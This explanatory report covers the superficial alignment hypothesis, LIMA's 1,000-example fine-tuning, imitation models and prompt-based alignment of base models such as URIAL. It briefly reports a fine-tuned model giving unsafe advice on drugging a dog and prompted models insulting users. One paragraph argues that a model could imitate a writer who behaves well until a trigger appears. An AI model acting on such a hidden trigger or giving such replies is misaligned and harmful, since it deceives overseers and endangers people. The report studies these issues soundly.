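# The superficial alignment hypothesis and in-context alignment of base models

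## Base models, assistant training and what the hypothesis claims

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that the large language model behind a chatbot gains nearly all its knowledge and ability during pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it how to present them to a user. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, most of it gathered from the web. In post-training, developers train it further, on far less material, to answer questions and carry out instructions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis and gave it its standard wording in *LIMA*. Researchers have since disagreed about whether it is true and, almost as often, about what it means.

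### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Its training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This requires no human labelling, because the correct next token is already in the text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside the field, says that pretraining uses trillions of tokens.

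To produce text, a system uses the same predictions to pick a next token, appends it, and repeats the process. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and it tends to give dull and repetitive text. Most systems instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and control the randomness with a temperature τ. The sampling code raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a lower τ favours the more probable tokens. In Barolo's example, a model might give "participants" a probability of 8% and "students" 3% after the words "The study found that", odds of about 2.7 to 1. Those odds grow to about 7 to 1 at τ = 0.5 and shrink to about 1.6 to 1 at τ = 2.

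Because nothing in this procedure marks a question as a request, a base model continues it with whatever tends to follow such words in its training text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based charities, a deadline in a gambling law, plant breeders' rights, and calendar facts for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, answers in two sentences, saying that Bush was president and giving the dates of his terms. The right name comes first in both outputs, which roughly illustrates the intuition behind the hypothesis.

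*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists what an untuned model usually does when given a question: it repeats the question, adds further questions, supplies more background, or answers incoherently or unhelpfully. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might continue with requests to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a request like that on a web page could easily be one item in a list of similar requests.

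### How post-training makes an assistant

Most later work uses a variation of the recipe in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors took about 13,000 prompts and wrote the responses they would want to see, and OpenAI trained the model to predict those responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, and only the text changes, from web pages to prompts paired with good answers.

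In the second step, the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict their preferences by giving each response a single score. In the third step, the assistant model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant model's weights to favor higher-scoring responses. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning supplies a target for each token, whereas preference training uses judgments of whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and updates the weights directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

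Since late 2024, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has also become prominent. It bases the reward on a check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct, rather than on human preferences. Its share of training compute is growing. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and he expects the proportion to rise. The hypothesis dates from May 2023, when post-training meant supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, aimed largely at conversation, and one has to read the original claim with that in mind.

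### Prompting with examples, and how to score the result

Prompting can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. If a prompt contains a few questions, each followed by a good answer, and then a new question, the most probable continuation is another good answer. This is called few-shot prompting, and its main limit is the length of text the model can take in at once. When OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, its labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time, so the prompt closed some of the gap but left much of it.

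Those percentages are win rates, meaning the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers one model's response to another's. Zhou and colleagues also let their judges declare that neither response was significantly better, so a figure for "equal or better" includes ties and can be higher than the win rate alone. Win rates suit open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the score is the proportion the model gets right.

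A judge's preferences and benchmark accuracy can disagree sharply. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 1,000 examples each. One copy was trained on general assistant-style examples from LIMA, the other on worked solutions from GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems. On the GSM8K test, the assistant-style copy answered 14.7% of the problems correctly and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging answers to the same problems, preferred the assistant-style copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24% of the time. On questions that require chaining several facts together, the two measures agreed, and the copy trained for the task had both higher accuracy (36% against 21%) and more wins (57% against 20%). A win rate can therefore give some indication of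 correctness, but it is not a reliable measure, presumably because a judge can prefer a fluent, chatty answer to a terse correct one.

Labelers preferred the InstructGPT models to GPT-3, but they scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and HellaSwag. OpenAI called this drop an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

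Benchmarks are biased in the opposite direction. Many graders look for an answer in a set format, and Lambert notes that they mark a model wrong if it ignores the format, regardless of its knowledge. Base models often do ignore it, so evaluators often skip generation for them and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers. A test of the hypothesis may exaggerate the effect of a small amount of style training if it uses win rates, or understate what the base model could already do if it uses a benchmark with a strict format.

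### The wording of May 2023

The idea predates its name. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* described InstructGPT's training as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. It argued that the training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

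Zhou and colleagues turned this into a definition. In their words, "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". What remains for alignment is to teach the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The odd phrase in the second half carries most of the content. A base model has seen forum threads, exam papers, adverts and expert answers, and its predictions blend them all. The paper offers no formula, but one natural way to write the thought down is

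P(response | prompt) = Σ P(format | prompt) × P(response | prompt, format),

with the sum running over formats. On this reading, post-training changes the first factor, how likely each kind of document is, and hardly touches the second, what the model would write within a given kind. A question followed by a helpful answer was always among the possibilities. Post-training makes it the usual one.

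If alignment is largely a matter of learning style, then "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model sufficiently. Zhou and colleagues tested this corollary of the hypothesis with LIMA, a model they fine-tuned on 1,000 curated examples. The hypothesis predicts success with few examples, but such success doesn't establish the hypothesis, because a small dataset might also change something deeper than format.

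Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise meaning in the hypothesis, and propose a substitute based on the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. The vagueness has allowed the hypothesis to be restated in a stronger form. Raghavendra and colleagues, who argue against it, restate it as the claim that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining and that a few examples can "saturate" its performance, whereas Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely" and "sufficiently tune". A result that refutes the stronger version may not refute the original.

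### Four claims under one name

People who cite the hypothesis may have any of the following in mind:

1. Knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining.
2. A small number of examples is enough to turn a base model into an assistant.
3. Post-training changes mainly style and format.
4. The assistant's character already existed in the base model, and post-training only brought it out.

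These claims can be true or false separately. For example, someone can accept that abilities come from pretraining but deny that a few examples are enough to bring them out. Lambert's "elicitation" view is close to this. He thinks the base model determines most of what the final model could become, but that drawing this out takes a great deal of work. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that differed mainly in post-training. He considers the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, and thinks even the elicitation view is likely to hold only for lighter post-training recipes.

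Post-training can alter more than style even when the knowledge comes from pretraining. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on whether a German text had a human or an AI author. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training on average made those answers less sensitive to the difference. Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether negated statements were true. Classifiers recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training repaired their answers. In both cases, the relevant information was largely present before post-training, but post-training changed how often the answers were correct. Small datasets can also change more than format. Adding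 2,000 labelled authorship judgments to the fine-tuning data improved the models' judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed their judgments of chat messages.

Zhou and colleagues make the claims about knowledge, few examples and style, but not the one about character. They describe responses "in the style of a helpful AI assistant" and treat that style as something they supply. They wrote 200 of the training answers themselves in a uniform tone, and they filtered out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person. A character, as this report later uses the term, is a stable pattern of values, dispositions and self-description, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that LLaMA could already portray one. The view that post-training selects such a character, called the character selection view, needs separate evidence.

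The hypothesis, as Zhou and colleagues state it, does not imply or require a neutral base model with a removable layer of assistant behavior on top. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists that picture among its errors, on the grounds that fine-tuning and RLHF update the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, and that pretraining data already carry norms and biases.

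In the papers on this hypothesis, "alignment" mostly means getting a model to act as a helpful assistant, whereas in AI safety it usually concerns whether a system has good values or pursues the goals its designers intended. Lin and colleagues use "alignment tuning" as a name for supervised fine-tuning plus RLHF, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with the safety literature. The two meanings overlap somewhat, since OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to be honest and harmless as well as helpful. But OpenAI also stated that it had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly its labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. In LIMA's training set, 13 of the 1,000 prompts involved some toxicity or ill intent, and the other 987 mostly taught the model how to answer a question well.

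## Fine-tuning on a thousand curated examples

The corollary about small datasets is the easiest part of the hypothesis to test. To make LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They compared LIMA with the leading chatbots of April 2023.

### Where the examples came from

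If post-training only teaches a format, the responses in the training set should resemble one another while the prompts vary as much as possible. Zhou and colleagues built their dataset on that principle. They took 750 examples from websites and wrote or edited the other 250 by hand.

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400 examples, half from 75 science and technology sites and half from 99 others on subjects such as cooking and travel. Programming is the most popular subject there, so Zhou and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 3 to draw more evenly across sites. Within each site, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. An automatic filter then discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or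 referred to other answers. It also removed links and images but kept lists and code blocks.

Another 200 examples came from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, with the title as the prompt and the article as the response. Zhou and colleagues replaced the opening "This article" with "The following answer". These responses average 1,811 tokens, so wikiHow provides a fifth of the examples but nearly half of the roughly 750,000 tokens in the dataset. The last 150 web examples are stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative writing. Zhou and colleagues picked these by hand because Reddit users often upvote jokes over useful answers.

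The researchers wrote the prompts and answers for 200 of the remaining 250 examples. Most of these answers acknowledge the question before answering it, which improved the model in early trials, perhaps because it works a little like an instruction to think step by step. The other 50 examples came from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks such as summarizing and paraphrasing. The researchers took one example from each of 50 tasks and did some light editing.

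The figure of 1,000 therefore does not reflect how much selection went into the examples. Years of voting and moderation had already sorted the web answers before the filters ran. Zhou and colleagues list the mental effort of constructing such examples as the main limitation of their approach, and say it is hard to scale up.

### Training and choosing when to stop

The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model went through the dataset 15 times in batches of 32 examples, or about 31 weight updates per pass. The step size started at 0.00001 and fell to a tenth of that. A new token, with no prior meaning from pretraining, marked the end of each speaker's turn so that the model could learn when to stop. Zhou and colleagues also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. The dropout rate increased from zero at the bottom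 layer to 30% at the top.

Deciding when to stop was harder. The usual guide is perplexity on text held back from training:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens) ),

where N is the number of tokens. A lower value means better prediction, and a rising value on held-back text normally means that the model has begun to memorize its training set. On 2,000 held-back Stack Exchange examples, LIMA's perplexity rose as training continued, but so did the quality of its responses, as graded by ChatGPT. The 7B and 30B versions of LLaMA behaved similarly. Zhou and colleagues therefore ignored perplexity and chose a version by hand, from between the fifth and tenth passes, by looking at its responses to 50 development prompts.

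The choice adds a little human judgment beyond the 1,000 training examples. The perplexity result is more interesting, because LIMA became worse at predicting what a good forum answer would contain even as ChatGPT rated LIMA's own answers more highly. This fits the idea that the model was learning a manner of answering, though memorizing the training set could also raise perplexity.

### The human comparison

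The test set had 300 prompts, 70 of them from Reddit. Zhou and colleagues split their own prompt-writers into two groups, and the other 230 prompts came from the group that had not written the training examples. The researchers concede that the groups were in significant contact beforehand, which led to some shared assumptions in the data. Each model produced one response per prompt, and crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's. The last column below leaves out ties.

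| Rival | Workers preferred LIMA | Neither significantly better | Workers preferred the rival | LIMA's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 67% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% | 56% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% | 44% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% | 24% |

The paper's abstract reports that LIMA's responses were equivalent to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. These figures combine ties with wins. Workers strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases, and when they had a preference, they chose GPT-4 about three times as often as LIMA, so the 43% does not mean the two models were nearly even.

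The results were similar with GPT-4 as the judge, and it chose LIMA's response over its own 19% of the time. The judgments were reasonably consistent, although this doesn't establish what they measured. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time, counting half a point when only one of the two judges called a tie.

Most of the comparisons in the table can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, because the rival models differ from LIMA in both. GPT-4 may have won because of its base model, its RLHF, or both. The exception is Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for an earlier project. LIMA beat it two to one, excluding ties, which shows that a small dataset of good examples can beat a large one of mediocre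 examples. The most important test of the hypothesis would compare a small dataset with a large, careful post-training effort on the same base model, and the Alpaca comparison doesn't do this.

### Absolute ratings and safety

Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They found that 12% failed to meet the requirements of the prompt, 38% met them, and 50% were excellent. Most of these prompts were similar in format to a training example, such as a request for advice or a letter. To test LIMA on unfamiliar formats, the researchers gathered 20 prompts without a similar training example, including a request for a stand-up routine about a power company. The failure rate rose to 20%, while 45% of the responses were still excellent. With only 20 prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

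The safety check was even smaller, with 30 sensitive test prompts. LIMA's training data included 13 harmful prompts, each paired with a response that partly or fully refuses and explains why. The model responded safely to 80% of the test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but did worse when the malice was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA replied, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before", and described the forms in which the drug is sold. The reply was unsafe, and it read like a person's forum post rather than an AI assistant's answer. Fine-tuning had made LIMA usually write like an assistant, but it could still write in other styles.

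### Diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues tested which properties of the data mattered by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and having ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of five responses to each test prompt on a scale of 1 to 6. They used at least 2,000 examples here because training this smaller model on 1,000 was less stable.

To test diversity, they compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples, which cover many kinds of questions, with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher, though the two sources also differ in other ways, as the paper acknowledges. To test quality, they compared filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange examples, and filtering raised the score by about half a point. To test quantity, they increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples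 up to 16-fold, and the score stayed flat.

The flat line shows that a few thousand examples are enough to learn what this grader rewards, much of which is format. The grading instructions define each score by relevance, clarity, completeness, detail and organization, and never mention accuracy. A response can earn the top score only if it explicitly uses headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The experiment therefore did not measure whether more examples made the answers correct more often. This makes it doubtful that the flat line means additional post-training data is useless. The additional examples also came from the same source, so the experiment increased quantity without adding new kinds of task.

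### Thirty dialogues

Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contains a single exchange. Zhou and colleagues tested the model in ten live conversations. It could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of the conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. They then wrote ten dialogues, adapted another twenty from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned a new model from LLaMA on all 1,030 examples. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the proportion of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The new model was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three.

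A smaller trial had a similar outcome. An early version of LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. Adding six training examples with such constraints enabled it to write a marketing plan under five prescribed headings, although none of the six was a marketing plan. For this trial, the paper shows only two outputs and gives no failure rate.

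The dialogue result is probably the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis. Thirty conversations are far too few to teach a model from nothing how to keep track of what "it" refers to three turns later. The model must have had most of that ability already, and the examples made it use the ability reliably. The test was tiny and the researchers graded their own model, but a fall from 15 failures to 1 is hard to explain by generous grading alone. The result concerns an ability that predicting web text constantly requires, and it leaves open what happens with abilities the base model has barely learned.

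### Was the evaluation too thin?

LIMA's evaluation consists almost entirely of preference judgments by people and chatbots. The paper reports no results on standard benchmarks, although running them would have cost much less than hiring crowd workers. It doesn't test general knowledge, working code, or how often the model repeats common falsehoods. Because the paper claims that fine-tuning exposes "knowledge and capabilities" from pretraining, its evaluation should have measured them.

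Average preference is also a poor test of RLHF, which developers use partly to make bad responses rare. A model could win most comparisons and still occasionally do something appalling. LIMA's safety test is too small to show precisely how often the model responds badly. LIMA gave safe responses to 24 of 30 prompts, for a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. The researchers wrote many of the prompts themselves and reported no scores for GPT-4, Claude or Bard on the same 30, so the paper doesn't show whether 80% was good for the time. Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response.

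A more theoretical objection is that a base model has learned to imitate harmful and dishonest writers as well as helpful ones, and a dishonest writer who behaves well until some trigger appears could have produced all 1,000 training responses. Training on those responses therefore can't distinguish the honest writer from the dishonest one, whereas RLHF can at least penalize bad behaviour when it appears. The argument works against expecting a small dataset to guarantee safety. It is less clearly an argument against the hypothesis, which is only that a few examples can "sufficiently" tune a model, with no definition of what would be sufficient.

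Human comparisons have advantages over benchmarks, whose questions often leak into pretraining data. GPT-4 was also the strongest model available, so losing to it by a wide margin was understandable for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The paper's choice of a preference test is therefore defensible, but the test is still poor at detecting wrong answers.

### A chatbot's manner without its accuracy

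*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, also reported wrong answers that pleased the judges. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online with smaller collections of ChatGPT answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's responses as good as or better than ChatGPT's. As with LIMA, that figure includes ties.

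On benchmarks of general knowledge, coding and factual questions, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, the 7B base model scored 17 and its imitation version scored 10. The 13B model fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues attribute these drops to tension between the conversational training data and the benchmarks. Part of the loss may therefore come from the format of the answers, since Natural Questions counts only exact matches with short answers.

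The style, by contrast, transferred almost completely. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. This was close to the 83% agreement between two separate ChatGPT answers. The share of responses in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was completely wrong. Crowd workers who lacked expertise in the subject or time to check could easily miss such errors. GPT-4 showed the same tendency when used as a judge.

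These results show that the test LIMA passed can miss widespread inaccuracy. They don't show that LIMA itself was inaccurate, because it learned from human answers rather than ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues still accept the first half of the superficial alignment hypothesis. They found that larger base models helped far more than additional imitation data, and they conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that fine-tuning trains the model to extract what it knows. They also warn that examples containing facts the base model never learned may train it to guess.

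One result slightly complicates that picture. Gudibande and colleagues found that training on about 6,000 synthetic questions in the style of Natural Questions raised the 7B model's score from 17 to 22 and the 13B model's from 20 to 27. The gains might reflect new knowledge or practice at giving short factual answers, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

### LIMA's data on other base models

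Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran the benchmarks that the LIMA paper lacked. In *LIMIT*, they fine-tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's examples and compared them with copies trained on 56,000 to 59,000 examples of more conventional language tasks. GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-trained 30B model to the conventionally trained one 60.7% of the time. On a suite of 34 benchmarks, however, the LIMA-trained models beat their base models but scored below the conventionally trained ones, and at 30B the gap was widest in reading comprehension.

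A random 1,000 of the conventional examples were enough for the 30B model to match the benchmark results of training on the full set, and 5,000 were enough for the 7B model, so dataset size does not explain the difference. Models trained on these subsets did badly when GPT-4 was the judge, and at 30B they lost to models trained on LIMA's data 79.5% of the time. Training on a mix of the subset and LIMA's examples gave good results on both the benchmarks and GPT-4's evaluation. A thousand examples can therefore be enough, but only for tasks like those in the examples, and choosing each example carefully matters less than the LIMA paper suggests. Jha and colleagues did not repeat their training runs to measure random variation, and they acknowledge that GPT-4 may simply have favored longer answers.

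*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) challenged the need for careful curation more directly. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from the 52,000 machine-written Alpaca examples. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers in 46.3% of comparisons with a Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on LIMA's examples, and preferred the LIMA model's answers in 28.3%. GPT-3.5 had given most of the long examples only middling quality scores. Longer answers don't seem to explain the preference, because the two models wrote answers of similar length. On Llama 2 13B, however, LIMA's examples still produced better results until Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticize and rewrite the long responses.

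They also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures a model's win rate, or how often a judge prefers its response to one from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Base model | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | LIMA, 1,000 examples | Longest Alpaca, rewritten, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.74% | 2.74% | 6.00% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.90% | 5.64% | 8.44% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.42% | 6.76% | 11.74% |

The LIMA column is consistent with the claim that performance depends mostly on the base model, since Mistral 7B scores more than twice as high as Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on the same 1,000 examples. All the scores are far below the widely cited 43%, but that figure came from a model about nine times as large, was measured against an older opponent, and included ties.

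Zhao and colleagues' results also allow a comparison missing from the original paper, between a small dataset and a full post-training effort on the same base model. Meta's Llama 2 Chat 7B, made with about 27,000 examples and 3 million preference judgments, scored 4.96%. The model trained on LIMA's data scored well below that. The model trained on the rewritten examples scored above it, and reached 7.88% when random noise was added to its inputs during training. An open model that used 326,000 examples and 64,000 preference judgments scored higher still, at 8.20%. The 7.88% score is impressive for 1,000 examples, but GPT-3.5 is itself heavily tuned, and its rewriting passes on some of what it learned from OpenAI's post-training, in a style that a GPT-4 judge may well favour. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety, which took up much of Meta's effort.

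### Newer models and larger datasets

Small selections have continued to do well. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that the best 1% of the Alpaca examples can outperform the full set on the first two generations of LLaMA. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that a selected tenth of the data beat the whole in nearly every evaluation, including standard benchmarks, and attributes this to redundancy and noise in the full set. That conclusion is sensible, but it limits what the result can show, because beating a noisy dataset with its best part is much easier than matching a modern post-training pipeline. The training runs being compared also sometimes differ in more than the number of examples. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025),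 the models trained for 15 epochs on sets of 1,000 and 3,000 examples but for only 3 epochs on the full set.

Developers train widely used models on hundreds of thousands to millions of examples, far more than 1,000, as Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They tested methods for selecting datasets of that size from a pool of 5.8 million examples, and most did worse than random selection. The best method compared the base model's internal representation of each candidate with those of sample questions from the target tasks, and kept the closest matches. Llama 2 7B trained on 326,000 examples chosen this way averaged 50.9 across seven tests, about the same as when trained on the entire pool, and did better with more than a million. Llama 3.1 8B trained on 939,000 examples chosen by the same method averaged 76.1, compared with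 73.3 for an expert-designed mixture of equal size and 74.7 for a random one balanced across sources.

Most of a large dataset is therefore dispensable, but what remains is still hundreds of times larger than LIMA's. Another experiment by Ivison and colleagues suggests why. They trained a separate copy of Llama 2 7B for each of the seven tests, using just 10,000 examples selected for that test, and these models averaged 50.5. The single model needed 326,000 examples to do about as well on all seven. Training takes few examples when the target is narrow, such as a conversational manner or one type of question, but more when a single assistant has to be good at everything.

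## Prompting an untuned model to act as an assistant

Training on LIMA's 1,000 examples still changed the model's weights. In-context alignment leaves the weights of a base model unchanged and uses text in the prompt to make it act as an assistant. In some sense, the model could already do whatever the prompt gets it to do. But the prompt also contains information, and the main difficulty in interpreting these experiments is deciding how much of the result to credit to it.

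### Early prompts and retrieved examples

In 2021, before OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic put sample conversations ahead of the user's message. The conversations all showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and the base model continued the pattern. According to Lin and colleagues, Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work used a prompt with 14 examples and about 7,000 tokens. Anthropic used the prompt as a first step in post-training, combining it with context distillation, which trains a model to respond without the prompt as it would have responded with it.

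Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, tested whether a prompt could replace fine-tuning. He used 9,716 questions that volunteers had written for an open assistant project, each paired with an answer from GPT-3.5. For each test question, a search program found the most similar questions in this collection. Han put these questions and their answers before the test question, with the closest match last, and included as many pairs as would fit into 3,000 tokens (9.4 on average).

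Adding examples to the prompt raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model's win rate against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 11.4% to 78.4%, as judged by GPT-4 on LIMA's 300 test prompts. Meta's tuned version of the same model reached 84.1%, and the 70B base model reached 88.5% with the same prompting method. Both 13B models did worse against ChatGPT, with the prompted base model winning 16.3% of comparisons and Meta's tuned model winning 30.7%.

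Han also reports that the prompted model slightly outscored Guanaco 13B, a model fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples. This doesn't show that prompting is as good as fine-tuning, because Guanaco was built on the first LLaMA and Han used Llama 2. When Han gave the first LLaMA retrieved examples, it scored only 36.7%, although its shorter context fit an average of just 3.2 examples.

Randomly chosen examples raised Llama 2 13B to 62.9%, so about three-quarters of the improvement didn't depend on matching the examples to the question. This suggests that most of what the model took from the prompt was general, such as that a question should get an answer.

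The prompted models did not refuse consistently. When Han asked for a brutal roast full of swearing, both the 13B and the 70B model politely declined in some samples and insulted the user in others. Of the five closest examples in the prompt, two were requests GPT-3.5 had refused and three were harmless requests it had answered. Han suspects this mixture caused the inconsistency.

### How URIAL works

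Lin and colleagues dropped the search and wrote a single prompt to use for every question. They called it URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". The prompt is 1,011 tokens (671 words) long and consists of a system message followed by three examples.

Lin and colleagues adapted their system message from the one Meta supplies with Llama 2 Chat. The message introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, and tells the model that it is the assistant. It then instructs the model to give well-structured, detailed and engaging answers, forbids harmful or false content, and allows the assistant to refuse some controversial questions.

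The three example questions ask about common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Lin and colleagues had noticed that people often disliked the answers a base model gave after plain examples, even when the facts were right, so they restyled the example answers to resemble those of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A plain answer to the energy question might only name solar and wind power. The restyled one opens with a greeting, lists five sources in numbered points, each with a topic, a colon and details, then adds a summary and invites further questions. The answer about torture expresses sympathy, declines the request, and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft.

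The three examples contain almost no facts that could help with an unrelated question, so when a model with this prompt correctly explains, say, how vaccines work, the facts must come from pretraining. But the prompt does supply an assistant's manner, since Meta wrote the original rules for a tuned model and the examples imitate two other tuned models. Success with URIAL therefore shows that a base model can pick up an assistant's manner from three examples, but not that it already defaulted to that manner, or to any particular assistant, without them.

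### Scores on a five-point scale

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 prompts from existing collections. GPT-4 rated the responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of the responses to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average over all six qualities. The first column gives results for prompts that added only a simple template marking where the question ended and the answer began.

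| Base model | Template only | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-3.5 scored 4.75 and the best version of GPT-4 scored 4.80. With the prompt, the two stronger base models scored higher than their tuned versions and close to OpenAI's models. Lin and colleagues conclude that when the base model is good, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF may matter less than people had assumed, at least for the kinds of request they tested. They still recommend fine-tuning for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

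Safety makes up one-sixth of each average and accounts for much of the variation. On Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues also tried using Han's method to retrieve examples from a pool of 800,000, which gave an average of 3.72. Safety accounts for more than half of the gap between that score and URIAL's, with retrieval scoring 2.17 and URIAL 4.29. On the other five qualities, retrieval averages 4.03, URIAL 4.34 and the tuned model 4.36. For ordinary requests, URIAL nearly matched Meta's post-training even on the weakest of the three models.

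The rules probably account for much of the improvement in safety. Lin and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B with a shorter prompt whose only example was the one about renewable energy, and safety still rose from 1.50 to 4.88. A list of energy sources could hardly have taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Using eight examples instead of three raised Llama 2 7B's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered all its other scores. Changing the examples had little effect on Mistral 7B, which scored 4.64 with a different set of three.

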